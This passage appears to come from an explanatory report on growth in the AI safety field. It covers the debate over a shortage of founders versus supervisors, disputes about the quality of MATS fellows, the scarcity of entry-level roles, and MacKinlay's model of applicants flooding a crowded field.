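Kidd's explanation is that the field lacks founders and training programs. Researchers tend to get more status, better pay and better access to offices and advisers than founders, so people who could start an organisation have reason to do research instead. He also thinks grantmakers have held back the growth of new organisations, sometimes deliberately. He considers making the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would take annual growth of 33% to 78%. At 25% a year, it would become about six times larger in that time.

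Kidd notes that being a founder and fieldbuilder gives him a conflict of interest, and he describes the post as "hot takes". McAleese's list partly supports his case, since about 40% of the staff it counts work at organisations founded in 2023 or later. But nearly a third of those staff are at government bodies, which a private founder could not have started. Zurek found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. She thinks there may be enough founders but too little support for them.

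One commenter on Kidd's post argued that scaling the field doesn't require founders, because large employers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can take on many more people. The commenter didn't recommend this and thought expanding many of those organisations would do harm. Kidd replied that a great founder would do more for the field by starting a new research organisation or training program.

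They also disagreed about what new founders would build. The commenter expected many to make training environments to sell to the big AI companies, with little benefit to safety. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups with roots in the AI safety community, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The commenter answered that this business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two.

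### Too few supervisors

Zurek puts more weight on a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. Her main evidence is MATS's interviews with employers and funders. Interviewees said a senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality of supervision falls, so organisations look for people who can already work alone. When judging candidates, they relied most on having worked with them or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague. Some found three months too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision, which limits how much a fellowship can reassure an employer.

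A few larger organisations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. More founders or senior researchers would not create junior jobs at these organisations.

MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026, according to Kidd. This supply of mentors doesn't necessarily contradict this explanation, because a MATS mentor takes on a fellow for a few months, while an employer takes on someone for years. There can be plenty of people willing to mentor even if too few are able to employ someone. That would also allow fellowships to grow faster than the organisations that hire from them.

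Junior openings are scarce. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 roles that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, about four roles, had an entry-level title or required no more than two years' experience. Another 46% had senior titles, and most of the rest did not indicate seniority. The median minimum experience was four years among the 11 roles that specified one.

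The sample is small and includes only organisations with a public feed of their vacancies. Titles containing "intern" or "fellow" count as entry-level, so some of the four could be further training places instead of jobs. Employers also fill many senior posts without advertising them, which would make the junior share of all hiring even lower.

Besides a lack of supervisors, AI systems may help explain why there are so few junior openings. MATS's interviewees expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, as AI systems do more of it. They found that senior engineers were better at using these systems because they could recognise and correct badly designed code. If this is already affecting hiring, adding supervisors would help less than Zurek's explanation suggests.

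Founding more organisations could make the shortage of supervisors worse for a while, because new research groups need senior people and may recruit them from existing groups. Zurek suggests training more research managers, who don't have to be great researchers. Experienced people from other fields could also fill some senior posts, but they find it hard to enter AI safety. An article listed alongside *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* describes 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience, who called the move the most complicated career change they had made.

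Part of the gap may come from training people for the wrong jobs, which can leave research fellows unemployed while vacancies go unfilled. Most fellowships select for research skills, while Zurek reports that operations posts are among the hardest to fill. Many openings for generalists seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

### The dispute over quality

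Kidd's critics think expansion has lowered the quality of participants. If they are right, employers could be turning down more graduates because fewer are suitable. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, the critic who had questioned the need for founders wrote that the median MATS participant had got worse over the last few cohorts. The critic also claimed that half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk by the end of the program.

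The critic also thought that growth makes selection harder. As more people want to enter for prestige or pay, more of them learn to look like good candidates, and rejected applicants may push for lower standards. Kidd had argued that later programs and grantmakers could keep their standards high.

Kidd replied that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all risen consistently, although he had no charts ready to publish. He rejected the claim about existential risk, citing his own experience with the fellows. He thought the critic was noticing MATS's shift from theoretical work towards experiments, which meant the average fellow now spent more time running experiments and less time reading about strategy. Kidd considered this an improvement.

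The critic was not persuaded, because mentors who mainly want machine-learning skills would rate people with those skills highly. The critic asked whether MATS had ratings from the same mentors over several years, which would be a better test. Another commenter thought the real problem was the choice of mentors, and claimed that MATS had dropped nearly everyone working on the hard parts of alignment and replaced them with mentors working on easier, useless problems.

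Much of this disagreement is about what makes a good participant. Kidd measures technical ability, while his critics care more about whether participants understand the risk and choose the right problem. Conversion rates can't settle this, because a company that needs machine-learning engineers may hire a fellow whom the critics consider a poor addition to the field, and that hire would still raise MATS's rate.

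After advertising more widely for its summer 2023 cohort, MATS accepted that rapid growth carried risks, especially if advanced AI was still a long way off. It expected the average applicant to be somewhat weaker, but had not yet seen a large influx from the new channels. By 2025, Kidd wrote that he didn't really understand the concern about dilution. He expected a larger field to achieve more overall even if its average researcher became weaker.

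### The applicant's view

Applicants pay part of the cost of a crowded field. MacKinlay (2025), in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, models the choice facing Alice, an invented software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about a tenth of her income to charity. She has saved enough to spend six months looking for an AI safety job. The search is worthwhile for her if

applications per year × chance of success for each × value of getting the job > yearly cost of searching

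The value of the job includes any change in her salary and the good she expects to do, discounted because it lies in the future. If she cares enough about doing the work herself, even a small chance of success can justify the search.

For the field as a whole, Alice's contribution if she gets the job is only the difference between her work and that of the person the employer would otherwise have hired. Each extra applicant slightly improves the expected quality of the people hired, but applicants whose searches fail have given up donations and useful work they could have contributed. Neither employers nor the organisations that encourage people to apply bear that loss.

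How many applicants are too many depends on how much candidates differ. A larger pool soon stops helping if the best candidates are only somewhat better than the rest, but a much larger pool can be worthwhile if a few are many times more productive, because it is more likely to include one of them. Even then, the pool can grow too large. In one of MacKinlay's examples of this second case, the field does best with about 11,600 applicants, but individuals have reason to keep joining until there are about 178,000.

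These results come from an invented example and are not estimates of the real applicant pool. MacKinlay also thinks the problem is less serious for people early in their careers, as many fellows are, because they give up less by trying. The model shows how sensible individual choices could produce too many applicants. Establishing that they have done so would require data on success rates and on the spread of candidate quality, which MacKinlay found to be unavailable.

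Programs' conversion rates don't fill this gap, because they leave out rejected applicants. MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants in summer 2026. If 80% of those people end up working on AI safety, they will make up 4.6% of all applicants. Some of the 94% who didn't receive offers will enter through another program or find a job directly, but no published figure shows how many.

MacKinlay advises mid-career people to apply for a few jobs before leaving their current one. They could also apply for a grant to fund the career change, and treat a refusal as a sign that their chances are lower than they thought. One refusal is weak evidence, though. Zurek warns that selection is partly random and that similar programs use different criteria, so someone rejected by one program may be a good match for another.
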